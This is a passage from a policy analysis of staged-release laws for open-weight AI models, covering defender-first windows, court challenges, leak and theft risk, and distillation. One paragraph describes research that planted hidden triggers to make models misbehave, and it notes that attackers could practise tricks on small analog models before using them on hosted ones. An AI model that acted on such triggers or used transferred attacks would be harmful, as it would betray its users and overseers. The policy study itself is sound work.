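Commey's treatment of the defender-first window bears most directly on a statutory wait. The window creates a head start only if defenders finish putting protection in place before the public release and also before adversaries find a substitute. If defenders deploy at a yearly rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the chance of this is

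μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The next table applies the formula to two cases. The first uses the paper's baseline rates, at which defenders need about five months on average and adversaries about a year. In the second, defenders need two years and adversaries three months.

| Length of window | Fast defenders, slow adversaries | Slow defenders, fast adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 18% | 3% |
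| 60 days | 31% | 6% |
| 90 days | 42% | 7% |
| One year | 70% | 11% |
| No limit | 72% | 11% |

In the first case, extending the window from 30 to 90 days more than doubles the odds of success. In the second, even an unlimited wait fails about eight times in nine. A statute that set a fixed number of days would impose the same wait in both cases. Money and technical help would do more for slow defenders than extra time, because they raise μ.

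The formula describes one typical deployment, with no faulty patches and no leaks from the chosen defenders, so its percentages are probably too high for a real group of thousands of organisations.

### Why the results depend on the assumed ranges

Commey's fuller version adds the benefits of access, a penalty for being unable to recall published weights, and harm that grows faster as attackers get further ahead. At the baseline values, the defender-first window has the highest welfare score, at −1.067, narrowly ahead of safeguarded open weights at −1.112. Controlled access scores −1.459 and minimally restricted weights −1.955. The best window lasts 1.72 years, but Commey warns against treating that length as a recommendation because the calculation allowed a maximum of two years.

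Because the baseline values are assumptions, the calculation also covers 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, with each input drawn from its own range, and counts how often each policy comes out best. It then repeats this with narrower and wider ranges.

| Policy | Share of combinations won, middle ranges | Share won, wide ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
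| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% | 10.6% |

With narrow ranges, controlled access wins only 7.7% of combinations, and its share more than quadruples between the narrowest ranges and the widest. The increase comes entirely from the choice of ranges. Controlled access tends to win when opportunistic misuse is severe. In the middle ranges, it wins 2.5% of combinations in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2% in the highest, so extending that range upwards adds more combinations that it tends to win. The percentages measure the share of the chosen ranges in which each policy wins, and Commey says that they are not probabilities.

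Every run of the calculation assumes that more open policies bring larger everyday benefits, such as privacy and lower prices. In the baseline, safeguarded open weights bring more than four times the benefit of controlled access. The size of these differences varies between runs, but their order does not, and Commey calls this the calculation's most consequential structural assumption. Someone who thought hosted access delivered most of the benefit would find a stronger case for control.

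Narrowing the ranges would require data that nobody has collected. Commey lists six gaps: how long sophisticated adversaries need to find a substitute, how long defenders need, how quickly access turns into working protection, how many attackers would gain the capability only through public release, how much defence gains from broader participation, and how often providers' safeguards block legitimate defenders. Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws, could supply some of the data on how quickly access turns into working protection. The White House announced the clearinghouse in July 2026 and reported that it had begun receiving and ranking flaws, but gave no repair times.

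A legislature can't derive the right number of days from this work, but it could require developers and authorities to record these six quantities for every model released in stages, so that the second revision of the law is based on better figures than the first. Commey also recommends tying waiting periods to milestones, such as tested patches, protected systems, and support for organisations that couldn't otherwise fix the problem.

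### One deadline for officials and another for defenders

If publication depends on a milestone, such as every vendor finishing its repairs, vendors have little reason to hurry. Software security researchers addressed this problem long ago by setting deadlines. They usually give a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before telling the public, with a possible extension of 30 days. Landolt and colleagues trace the reasoning to an economic model in which the best deadline gives the vendor enough time to produce a patch but is short enough to make it start work promptly.

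A staged-release law could borrow this, as long as it sets separate deadlines for officials to decide whether a model is dangerous and for defenders to prepare once officials have found that it is. In the worked example, suppose the law set a single deadline and allowed publication on day 60 whatever the authority had found. Even if a test correctly identified the dangerous model on day 20, there would still be 60 days of exposure, no better than under the fixed delay.

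The authority's review period needs a clear starting point. Otherwise, a company could submit half its evidence and wait for the period to end, or the authority could keep the period from starting by calling the file incomplete. Giving the authority a week to list everything missing, with later additions allowed only for new facts, would limit both tactics.

For dangers that defenders can repair, such as software flaws, a 90-day waiting period with one possible 30-day extension is a reasonable first guess. The authority would grant the extension only if specific milestones had not been met, and would then rule again on the remaining danger. A three-month wait does little to reduce a biological danger, so the weights of a model that poses one should stay private until new evidence changes the assessment.

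Default release is harder to design because the models that officials fail to judge in time are unlikely to be a random sample. Suppose the default takes effect on day 60, the authority misses that deadline for one model in ten, and each dangerous model released by default adds 60 days of exposure. If the delays were random, the default would add an average of six days of exposure per dangerous model. If dangerous models take longer to judge and the authority is late for half of them, the average would be 30 days.

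The default when a deadline is missed should therefore depend on how much harm a mistake could do. If the next stage is a wider API, the developer can go ahead, because it can still withdraw access later. The same default works for weights if independent testers have already reported that the model is no more capable than the reference open models. For a more capable model, a missed deadline could pass the decision to an independent board, which would have a short period to rule on the evidence it had. The board might rule badly in a hurry, but any release of the weights would be a deliberate decision rather than the automatic result of a missed deadline.

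### Schedules that oblige developers to open their models

None of the three timing rules requires a company to publish anything. Two other proposals would set dates by which companies must release something.

The Manhattan Institute's *New Policy Memo*, by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, proposes requiring any American laboratory that accepts protection from antitrust law to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent testing. The laboratories want this protection so that they can cooperate against foreign theft and distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's answers).

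The schedule matters because open releases by American companies have been one-offs, so other businesses can't plan around them. Many turn to Chinese models, which accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. The scholars accept that the range of suitable models may be narrow, because a model has to be good enough to compete with the Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and different enough from a company's best product that releasing it doesn't reveal valuable secrets.

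If the schedule includes a safety test, then unlike a developer seeking permission to publish, a company that publishes only because it accepted the trade might be content to fail, since a failed test would excuse it from releasing anything. The agreement would need to make the company offer another model, perhaps an older one, by the same date.

The trade also depends on how much laboratories want the protection. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that current and former antitrust officials doubt laboratories need it. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would shield the big companies from competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law already leaves room for cooperation on safety. Under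 a 2014 policy statement, companies can usually share technical information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law.

That statement doesn't clearly cover agreements about how fast to develop models or when to release them. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat a promise among competitors to slow down as an agreement to restrict output, and that existing legal protections cover such promises only in part. A laboratory might therefore give up much more for permission to coordinate release dates than for permission to share warnings about theft. The Manhattan Institute's offer mostly covers theft and distillation, where the laboratories may need it least.

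The second proposal, by Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) in *Position*, would require any laboratory that releases a frontier model to publish a small "analog" of it one to three months later. The analog would have between 0.5% and 5% as many parameters, learn from the same training data, and then train on the larger model's answers. Before publishing the analog, the laboratory would have to check that it doesn't help people extract the larger model's abilities or break its safeguards. The scheme would be voluntary in the first year and compulsory from the second.

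The aim is to let outside researchers study something close to the frontier model while the frontier model's weights stay private. Upadhyay and colleagues cite experiments in which a correction found in a small model also worked in a larger one. In one experiment, researchers planted a hidden trigger that made models misbehave, and a correction learned on a model with half a billion parameters cut the trigger's success rate from nearly 100% to under 5% in models with 1.5 and 3 billion. In other experiments, the researchers transferred such corrections to a model with 8 billion. Frontier models can be hundreds of times larger than that, and it is an open question whether the corrections would still work in them.

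If a researcher's correction carries over from the small model to the large one, an attacker's trick might too. An attacker could practise on the small model unobserved, then try the trick on the hosted model. The required check is supposed to catch this, but it might take more than three months, so a law would have to state whether the check or the deadline takes priority.

Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, around 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model. The allowed sizes are much larger for the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so an analog of a closed model that size could have from 14 billion to 140 billion, and the upper figure is larger than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. An analog near the top of the range should therefore go through the same advancement test as any other open-weight model. One near the bottom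 could probably be released within the three months, so that researchers could study its internals while the full model is withheld.

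## Would a staged-release law survive a court challenge?

A company that had to keep a finished model's weights private for another three months would have good reason to sue. In the United States, it would probably argue that publishing weights is speech protected by the First Amendment, and that a duty to wait for official permission is the kind of restriction judges trust least. No court appears to have ruled on whether weights are speech, but cases about ordinary software suggest that a narrow law would probably survive and a broad one might not.

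### Speech and permission

A judge would first ask whether the First Amendment covers the activity. If it doesn't, the government needs only a reasonable basis for its rule. If it does, the rule can still stand, but how strongly the government must justify it depends on what the rule targets. A rule that targets a message faces strict scrutiny, so the government needs a compelling reason and must have no less restrictive way to act on it. A rule that restricts speech only as a side effect usually faces intermediate scrutiny. According to Lawfare's 2024 essay *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, such a rule must further a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and it must not restrict speech more than that interest requires.

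A prior restraint stops people from publishing something, whereas an ordinary penalty applies after publication. A newspaper that prints a libel may have to pay damages, but a judge will hardly ever forbid it to print the article. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, partly because they let officials silence a speaker before the public can judge the speech. A staged-release law has this form, since the developer must submit a model and wait for permission to release it. Under the First Amendment, courts prefer punishment after publication, but the main reason for staging the release of open weights is that such punishment comes too late.

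### Encryption, DVDs and printable guns

Programmers write source code in languages people can read. Software converts it into object code, the instructions a computer runs. Around 2000, three federal appeals courts considered whether publishing code was speech, and a fourth did so in February 2026.

| Case | What someone wanted to publish | What the court held | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
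| Bernstein v. US Department of Justice (Ninth Circuit, 1999) | Encryption source code | Source code used by cryptographers is expressive, so Bernstein won | Withdrawn, with no legal force |
| Junger v. Daley (Sixth Circuit, 2000) | Encryption source code | The First Amendment protects source code, subject to intermediate scrutiny | Still a precedent, but the court did not decide whether the export rule was lawful |
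| Universal City Studios v. Corley (Second Circuit, 2001) | Source and object code for unlocking DVDs | Code can be speech between programmers, but the ban was lawful | Still a precedent |
| Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey (Third Circuit, 2026) | Files for 3D-printing guns | The First Amendment does not cover purely functional code | A precedent, with a petition pending at the Supreme Court |

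As a doctoral student, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption method called Snuffle, but the State Department refused to let him publish its source code or a paper describing it. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, recounts how the appeals court sided with Bernstein because cryptographers use source code to state ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The court took no position on object code. It later withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government settled before the rehearing and allowed Bernstein to post his work. The slogan "code is speech" therefore rests largely on an opinion that is not binding precedent.

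In *Junger*, the court compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. Krause (2026), writing for the Third Circuit in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, rejected the comparison. She reasoned that code, unlike a score, can carry out a task merely because someone has written it.

Corley is the least helpful case for publishers. The court accepted that programmers can communicate with each other through code, even object code, but it held that a programmer's instructions to a computer are never protected speech. It upheld the ban because the ban targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs.

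### Do the cases extend to weights?

In a 2024 joint comment to NTIA, groups led by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) and Mozilla warned that courts could apply the First Amendment to export controls on publishing weights. Mozilla thought the argument for source code might also apply to information about weights. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), as quoted by NTIA, argued more firmly that weights, like object code, "communicate information to a computer", and that people who publish them have a protected speech interest.

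That version of the argument conflicts with Corley, in which the Second Circuit excluded communication with a computer. A better version would focus on researchers. Someone who publishes a small model with a paper so that other specialists can check the paper's findings is using the weights to communicate with them.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks weights fall comfortably on the non-speech side, because people mainly use them to make a machine act. Even a skilled engineer can't understand a list of billions of numbers without running the model or analysing it with other software. He also borrows an argument from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who warns that padlocks aren't speech just because handing someone a padlock is the best way to explain how it works. Otherwise, every object and act would be speech about itself.

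He considers the objection that weights resemble scientific data, which the First Amendment may protect even when nobody can read it unaided. He replies that people publish weights chiefly so that computers can use them, and only incidentally to describe something. He grants that restricting weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model at all, though most people already use models on a company's servers. In his view, the First Amendment would also apply if someone posted weights to protest regulation, although the government could still win.

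The Lawfare essay adds that no human writes the weights. Bartholdi (2026), in *AI + 1A*, sees more human choice in AI models. He argues that the First Amendment protects a company's choices about training data, the model's intended behaviour and guardrails, as well as the public's right to receive the model's answers. His paper is about outputs, but a developer could extend the argument to weights, which reflect those choices. Paradis (2024) also thinks regulating language models raises urgent questions. He points to Moody v. NetChoice, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court applied its protection of newspaper editors to social media companies that curate users' posts.

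For a large commercial model, Rozenshtein's position seems stronger. An authority that tests a copy with its refusals removed is measuring the model's abilities, and removing the refusals also removes many of the editorial choices that Bartholdi describes. His argument would be much stronger against a rule that restricted which opinions a model may express.

### The litigation of 2026

Defense Distributed is the closest recent case. New Jersey made it a crime to send files that can program a 3D printer to make a gun to anyone in the state who is not a registered or licensed manufacturer. The company, which publishes such files, sued and lost. Judge Krause held that anyone claiming protection for code must show that their use of it expresses ideas, and that judges should consider the kind of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, for what purpose, and what the code conveys.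 The complaint didn't explain enough about the files for the court to decide whether they qualified for protection.

Under this test, a company that publishes weights so that businesses can run a chatbot would struggle to claim free-speech protection, while a university group sharing a model for study would have a stronger case. But the court didn't consider model weights, and it didn't decide whether even the gun files in the case are speech.

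Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether communicative code needs any further sign of expressiveness to count as speech, and says the Third Circuit's ruling conflicts with other circuits' rulings. The Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) shows that the justices asked New Jersey for a response in September, after the state had waived its right to file one. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, and by 2 December the justices had not announced whether they would take the case. A ruling for the company would strengthen the argument that model weights are speech but wouldn't settle it, because a judge would still have to find that weights communicate something to people.

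The suit over the June export letter to Anthropic might have produced a ruling on AI models. Legion, which makes software for lawyers, employs Canadian developers who lost access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model (Business Standard, *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*). It argued that the government had exceeded its statutory powers (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). Legion dropped the suit after the government withdrew the order (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 2026), so no judge ruled on that argument.

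Another Anthropic case concerns retaliation. Mondaq's *Anthropic Prevails On Claims In The Northern District Of California* describes a federal trial court's ruling that the government violated the company's speech and due process rights by labelling it a supply-chain risk after it spoke out on AI policy and refused some military uses. The federal appeals court in Washington might still reach the opposite conclusion in a related case. The ruling doesn't make model weights speech, but a release authority that delayed a model because its developer had criticised the government would violate the First Amendment even if weights had no protection of their own.

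### Drafting the law to survive

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) recommends building speech protections into any licensing scheme for weights because nobody knows whether weights are speech. This seems sensible, since most of the protections would also make the scheme fairer.

The law's chances in court depend heavily on which dangers it targets. Withholding weights because they produce propaganda would face a much harder test than withholding them because they help people break into computers, since the propaganda rule targets what people will read rather than what the weights do. OpenAI's original reasons for withholding GPT-2 included fake news, so they would be a poor basis for an American statute. Biology falls somewhere in between, because the danger often lies in advice to a human reader. The Lawfare essay argues that courts have long permitted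 limits on speech that materially assists serious crimes, and that help with mass-casualty weapons would probably qualify.

Suppose Heron's developer had sued when the authority refused to let it publish in April. The government could point to the faults that the stripped copy found in industrial controllers, and to the fact that the model stayed available through the API while the company remained free to publish papers and source code. It could also show that the refusal ended once manufacturers had issued patches and a second test had shown a smaller danger. That record would probably satisfy intermediate scrutiny. If the authority had instead refused because Heron wrote unusually persuasive election leaflets, the company would probably win.

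A model must also be able to meet the standard. The Lawfare essay defended SB 1047, a California bill that no court tested because the governor vetoed it in 2024. The bill would have made developers either certify that a model lacked extremely hazardous abilities or add precautions that open-weight models probably couldn't meet. The essay accepts that regulators would break the law if they rejected certifications unread or deliberately set a standard nobody could meet, but argues that a demanding standard would be lawful even if no current model passed it. A secret threshold, like the classified cyber measure in the June 2026 order, would be harder to defend because a company couldn't tell what it had to prove.

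Deadlines and court review matter most if judges treat the law as a prior restraint on speech. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film-censorship system and required censors to go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof. In Thomas v. Chicago Park District (2002), the Court didn't require those procedures for park permits, because the permit rule did not depend on what applicants wanted to say, but it still expected clear standards and effective court review. A capability test that does not depend on a model's opinions could reasonably get the same, more lenient treatment.

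A cautious legislature could meet the stricter requirements anyway. The law could give an authority that refuses publication ten days to ask a court to confirm the refusal, and give the court 45 days to rule. If the authority refused on day 90, the developer would have a judge's decision by day 145.

The last rule of the sample advancement test sketched earlier is vulnerable here, because it keeps the weights private when the evidence is still unclear. That places the burden of proof on the developer, but under Freedman the censor must bear it. The legislature could write the rule as a separate clause, so that a court could strike it down and leave the testing, the ceilings and the waiting period in place. If a court did so, some models with uncertain dangers would reach the public.

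Replacing staged release with a disclosure duty wouldn't remove the legal risk. Sokhansanj and Arnold warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (2026) that compulsory disclosures may also violate the First Amendment, and they call California an early test case.

### Could the government act without a new statute?

The Commerce Department's export powers, the most obvious legal basis for staged release, are poorly suited to it. The June letter to Anthropic treated use of a hosted model by foreign nationals as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this was lawful. Inside the United States, the rule on foreign nationals applies only if the company "releases" technology to them, and a user who sends a prompt never sees the weights.

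Giving a foreign researcher a copy of the weights would probably be a release, so the rules could cover part of the researcher stage, though not giving a copy to an American citizen. The rules mostly stop applying at the last stage, because they exclude software that its owner has made widely available. It is unclear whether Commerce could use a letter to stop a first publication, because publishing would itself take the file outside the rules. The department could try to narrow the exclusion, as it did in 2020 for files ready to make a gun on a 3D printer. A new rule for weights would then be directly open to the speech arguments.

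The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency, is no better as a legal basis. Congress barred its use against "informational materials", and Legion argued that Fable and its answers qualified.

Export law also lacks the features that would make staged release defensible in court. Its restrictions depend on nationality and destination, and Congress exempted most decisions under the main export statute from the usual procedure for challenging agencies in court. Since 2024, judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so a novel reading is riskier than before. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that such controls can work only at the right chokepoints. A general duty to pass a test before publishing weights domestically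 would almost certainly need an act of Congress.

### The European test

European courts are less hostile to rules that apply before publication. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects expression, scientific research and the freedom to conduct a business, but legislators may limit these rights if the limit has a basis in law, leaves the core of the right intact and is proportionate. To decide whether a limit is proportionate, a judge asks whether it suits a legitimate aim, whether a milder one would work as well, and whether the burden is excessive for what it achieves.

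The closest precedent is Poland's challenge to an EU copyright law that in practice makes large platforms screen uploads before they appear. In 2022 the Court of Justice accepted that this limited freedom of expression, but upheld the law because it had enough safeguards, including a way for users to complain. But in 2014 the same court annulled a law that made telecom companies store records of nearly everyone's communications, largely because the law drew too few distinctions between people and had too few limits.

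On that reasoning, a fixed delay for every model would be the hardest form of staged release to defend in Europe. Testing can clear a harmless model in 20 days, so a government would struggle to justify a 60-day wait. A rule limited to the most capable models, with continued API access and a right to reapply, would be much more likely to survive. Inconclusive evidence would also weaken the authority's case less than in the United States. EU law lets institutions take precautions before scientists have settled how serious a risk is, provided they assess the available evidence carefully and review the measure as knowledge improves.

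The Commission would have to meet the same test if it used its existing powers to restrict a single model. The company could challenge the decision at the EU's General Court, but filing a case doesn't suspend the decision, so the weights would normally stay private during the case. A member state that passed its own staged-release law would face a further objection, because the AI Act sets common rules partly to stop countries from adding their own.

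## Does staging still work if the weights leak?

Even if a staged-release law survives in court, it depends on the developer keeping the weights private until the last stage. If the weights leak early, people who ignore licenses can get them at once, while law-abiding users keep waiting. The chance of a leak depends largely on how many people can copy the weights.

During API access and hosted fine-tuning, only the developer holds the model's weights. Some fine-tuning services let customers download the adjustments they have trained, but these do nothing without the underlying model.

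Outsiders can still get access they shouldn't have. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, recounts how a few members of a private chat group reached Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location using details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had stolen from another business. The group reportedly made no attacks with the model, but it still had access when the news broke. Nobody reported that the group had copied the weights, so Anthropic could still shut it out, though a developer can only revoke access that it knows about.

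### How the risk grows with each copy

If researchers receive copies of the weights, any of them could leak the weights, either deliberately or by getting hacked. Suppose each person has a 0.1% chance of doing so in any month, independently of the others. The chance that 20 people all keep the weights safe for three months is 0.999^60, or about 94%. For 1,000 people it is 0.999^3000, or about 5%.

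The 0.1% is an assumption, because nobody has measured the real rate. The table shows how much depends on it.

| People with a copy | No leak in three months, at 0.01% a month each | At 0.1% | At 1% | Average leak-free days out of 90, at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99% | 94% | 55% | 87 |
| 100 | 97% | 74% | 5% | 78 |
| 300 | 91% | 41% | Under 0.1% | 59 |
| 1,000 | 74% | 5% | Under 0.1% | 28 |

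The last column is more encouraging than the others. Even with 1,000 holders, defenders would have about four weeks on average before the first leak, which is enough to fix some software flaws.

Vetting, secure computers and penalties for careless recipients would lower the rate. A more valuable model would raise the rate, because more people would try to steal it. If all the recipients stored the weights with one cloud company, a single break-in could expose every copy, so that company's security would matter more than the number of recipients.

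A regulator would also have to count the people with access rather than the institutions. Anthropic limited Mythos to about 40 companies, but David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people in those companies probably had access. If those companies had held the weights, a regulator that counted 40 holders would have put the chance of no leak in three months at 89%, while one that counted 1,000 people would have put it at 5%.

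### Leaks by recipients

The best-known leak after LLaMA was of a model made by Mistral, a French AI company. Around 28 January 2024, an anonymous user posted it on Hugging Face as miqu-1-70b, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. The file was a compressed copy of an older model that Mistral had built on Llama 2.

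Mistral had put a watermark, a hidden identifying mark, in the copy. Using a different watermark for each recipient can show whose copy leaked, which may discourage deliberate leaks, but it can't undo a leak.

The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that the leaked model equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model at the time, in most early community tests. These were quick tests by enthusiasts, but they suggest that even an old, compressed copy can be useful. Recipients should therefore get the weakest version that lets them do their research, and the law should treat the leak of a compressed copy as a leak of the model.

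### Theft, and what it takes to prevent it

Someone who steals the weights does not need to be an approved recipient. RAND's report on securing model weights (2024) lists 38 methods of attack, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. The report draws on interviews with about thirty specialists and defines five levels of security, each by the attackers it should usually stop.

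| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access controls and multifactor login |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without easily copying them; two independent layers of defence |
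| 4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use; eight independent layers |

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve level 5, and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. In *Security*, an undated talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, though the companies don't publish their levels. If that is still roughly right, staging can delay amateurs and many criminals, but a legislature shouldn't count on it to keep weights from a determined government.

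RAND's specialists disagreed about two of the most useful controls. One was cutting the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which some considered essential and others thought unnecessary or unworkable. The other was limiting how fast data can leave the system, which can help because the files are so large. At one megabyte a second, a two-terabyte file would take 23 days to copy out, long enough for someone to notice. A copy compressed to a quarter of that size would take about six days.

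There is little public evidence of theft. RAND knew of one case, or arguably two (LLaMA and Mistral), in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. In both, the developer had already sent the weights to outsiders. But national security specialists told RAND that the public never learns about most attacks by the best-resourced states, so the lack of known thefts is weak reassurance.

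Recent incidents show other weak points, including the platforms that store gated weights. The intruder in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face reached some internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with public models. In October, US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on allegations that he had hidden a recording device in an executive conference room (Geo News' *FBI arrests Saudi national working at OpenAI over covert recording device* (2026)). OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights.

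### Replication and distillation

Even if a model's weights stay secret, leaked training techniques can help a competitor build a similar model. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that these techniques are much harder to contain than weights because they also exist in documents, conversations and people's memories. They report that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, replicating a model would take about 23% less computing after a three-month stage and 88% less after two years.

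Independent replication usually involves no wrongdoing, as with the students who rebuilt GPT-2, so there is nobody to punish. The regulator should instead test the replica and consider whether withholding the original still protects anyone.

Distillation, which means training a copy on another model's answers, doesn't require the weights, so it can happen while the developer offers only an API. A provider can limit each account's queries and watch for customers who collect answers in bulk, but a determined copier can spread the work over many accounts. The specialists RAND consulted agreed that the feasibility of such attacks was highly uncertain. The provider's filters should still keep some of the most dangerous answers out of the copy's training data.

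When the provider detects distillation, it should close the accounts involved and tell the regulator. The distilled copy is a new model with different weights, so whoever trained it should have to meet the staged-release rules before publishing it.

### What researchers lose by working on the developer's servers

Keeping the weights on the developer's servers removes most of the risk from recipients. Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* describes how much researchers can still do under this arrangement. Unlike ordinary hosted fine-tuning, the Tinker service lets them design the training method themselves while the model stays on the provider's machines. Redwood, which works on controlling AI systems, had early access to Tinker.

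Redwood thinks most of the machine-learning research inside leading AI companies could be done this way, or with small or unfinished models. Its estimate covers the companies' own staff, but outside researchers do much of the same work, including retraining a model to remove its refusals before testing it.

The main exception is research into a model's internal workings, such as the work on shallow refusals that Thinking Machines credits to open weights. Letting researchers upload analysis tools, as Shevlane suggested, would allow some of this research, but any tool that reads the weights could also be used to copy them. A public testing institute could instead keep one copy of the weights in a secure room for the few projects that need it.

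Researchers who test a model on the company's servers also need to know that it is the one the company plans to publish. The regulator could require a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that changes if the file does, and compare it with the hash of the final release.

Suppose the developer of the invented model Heron had sent its weights to thirty research groups of ten people each, instead of giving them access on its own servers. At the assumed leak rate of 0.1% per person per month, the chance of no leak during the five months that manufacturers needed to issue patches would be 0.999^1500, or 22%. If only 20 of the company's staff could access the weights, it would be about 90%. A law should therefore make access on the developer's servers the norm for the researcher stage, and require anyone who receives a copy of the weights to meet the same security level as the developer.

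### Does the duty end when the file is out?

The security commitment in the EU's code of practice covers unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The protections must last until the developer securely deletes the model or its weights become publicly available for download. The clause doesn't specify who must have made the weights available, so the developer's duty to protect them could arguably end if a thief posted them.

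Once a model's weights leak, it makes some sense to stop requiring the developer to guard that version. RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies of a model once it is public. But the developer should still have to guard any better version, keep monitoring its API and wait for permission before publishing the weights officially. An official release can offer a good deal that a leak does not. Commenters under the Mistral files, in *Might consider attribution*, begged the company for the uncompressed weights, which they expected to be better. An official release also gives businesses a valid license and someone to contact about faults.

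If the official version is still withheld after a leak, a clinic that obeys the law has to keep waiting while attackers use the leaked copy. The regulator should review the case quickly, perhaps within 14 days, and ask how far the file has spread and how much an official release would add to the risk. If the file is everywhere and an official release would add very little risk, further delay would protect hardly anyone, and the regulator should be able to end it.

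### Taking the reward out of a deliberate leak

A leak can help the company that suffers it. Several of the commenters called the Mistral episode a publicity win. Mensch didn't demand that Hugging Face remove the files and jokingly suggested that the person who posted them "might consider attribution". VentureBeat reported that before he explained the leak, some users had suspected Mistral of arranging it, because the company was known for releasing models without announcement. No evidence has emerged that it did, but under a staged-release law a company might be tempted to arrange a leak.

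Fines alone would be a weak deterrent to deliberate leaks because intent is hard to prove. If publishing early is worth $50 million to a company and investigators can prove one deliberate leak in five, the fine would have to exceed $250 million. A better starting point is a rule that a leak doesn't bring forward the developer's release date unless the regulator decides that the public would benefit. This needs no proof of intent, and it doesn't penalise a victim of theft, whose date stays the same. Until the release date, the developer shouldn't be allowed to license the leaked version or sell services built around it. If the regulator allows early release and poor security contributed to the leak, it could require the developer to pay over its extra profit.

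The advancement test needs a similar safeguard. If a later update to the sample test's baseline of open-weight models included leaked ones, a developer could leak its own model and pass by comparing the model with itself. The law should permanently exclude a developer's own leaked models from the baseline for that developer's models. The EU code has a similar gap. It exempts a model from the security commitment if a more capable model's weights are publicly available, and it doesn't distinguish between published and stolen weights.

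### Reporting a leak

Developers and recipients should have to tell the regulator within 24 hours of having good reason to suspect that weights have leaked. The duty should also cover unauthorised use of a hosted model, as in the Mythos case, because intruders may learn what the model can do before defenders finish their work. A report should identify the version, its known dangers and its hash. File-sharing platforms could use the hash to find exact copies, but not altered ones, whose hashes would differ.

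People who leak a file by accident may prefer to hide it, so the penalty for concealment should be much larger than the penalty for the accident. A recipient who reports a leak promptly should face a smaller penalty. The regulator could warn affected software makers privately before publicly confirming the leak, since an announcement would also tell attackers what to look for.

If a copy of Heron appeared online in July, three months into the manufacturers' five months of work, the company would report it by the next day. The authority would tell the manufacturers to fix the most dangerous remaining faults first and arrange API access without the filters that block legitimate security work. Customers who had already installed patches would be protected against the faults those patches fixed. The others would need temporary measures, such as disconnecting their controllers from the internet,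 until the remaining patches were ready.

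## What if a comparable model is released from another country?

A national staged-release law has two cross-border problems. A domestic developer might move abroad or publish through a foreign subsidiary to escape the duty, and a foreign developer not bound by the duty might publish an equally capable model while a domestic one waits. Careful drafting can deal with much of the first problem, for example by applying the duty to every company that a domestic parent controls, wherever it publishes. The second is harder and more pressing because the strongest open-weight models currently come from China.

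### How far open models trail closed ones

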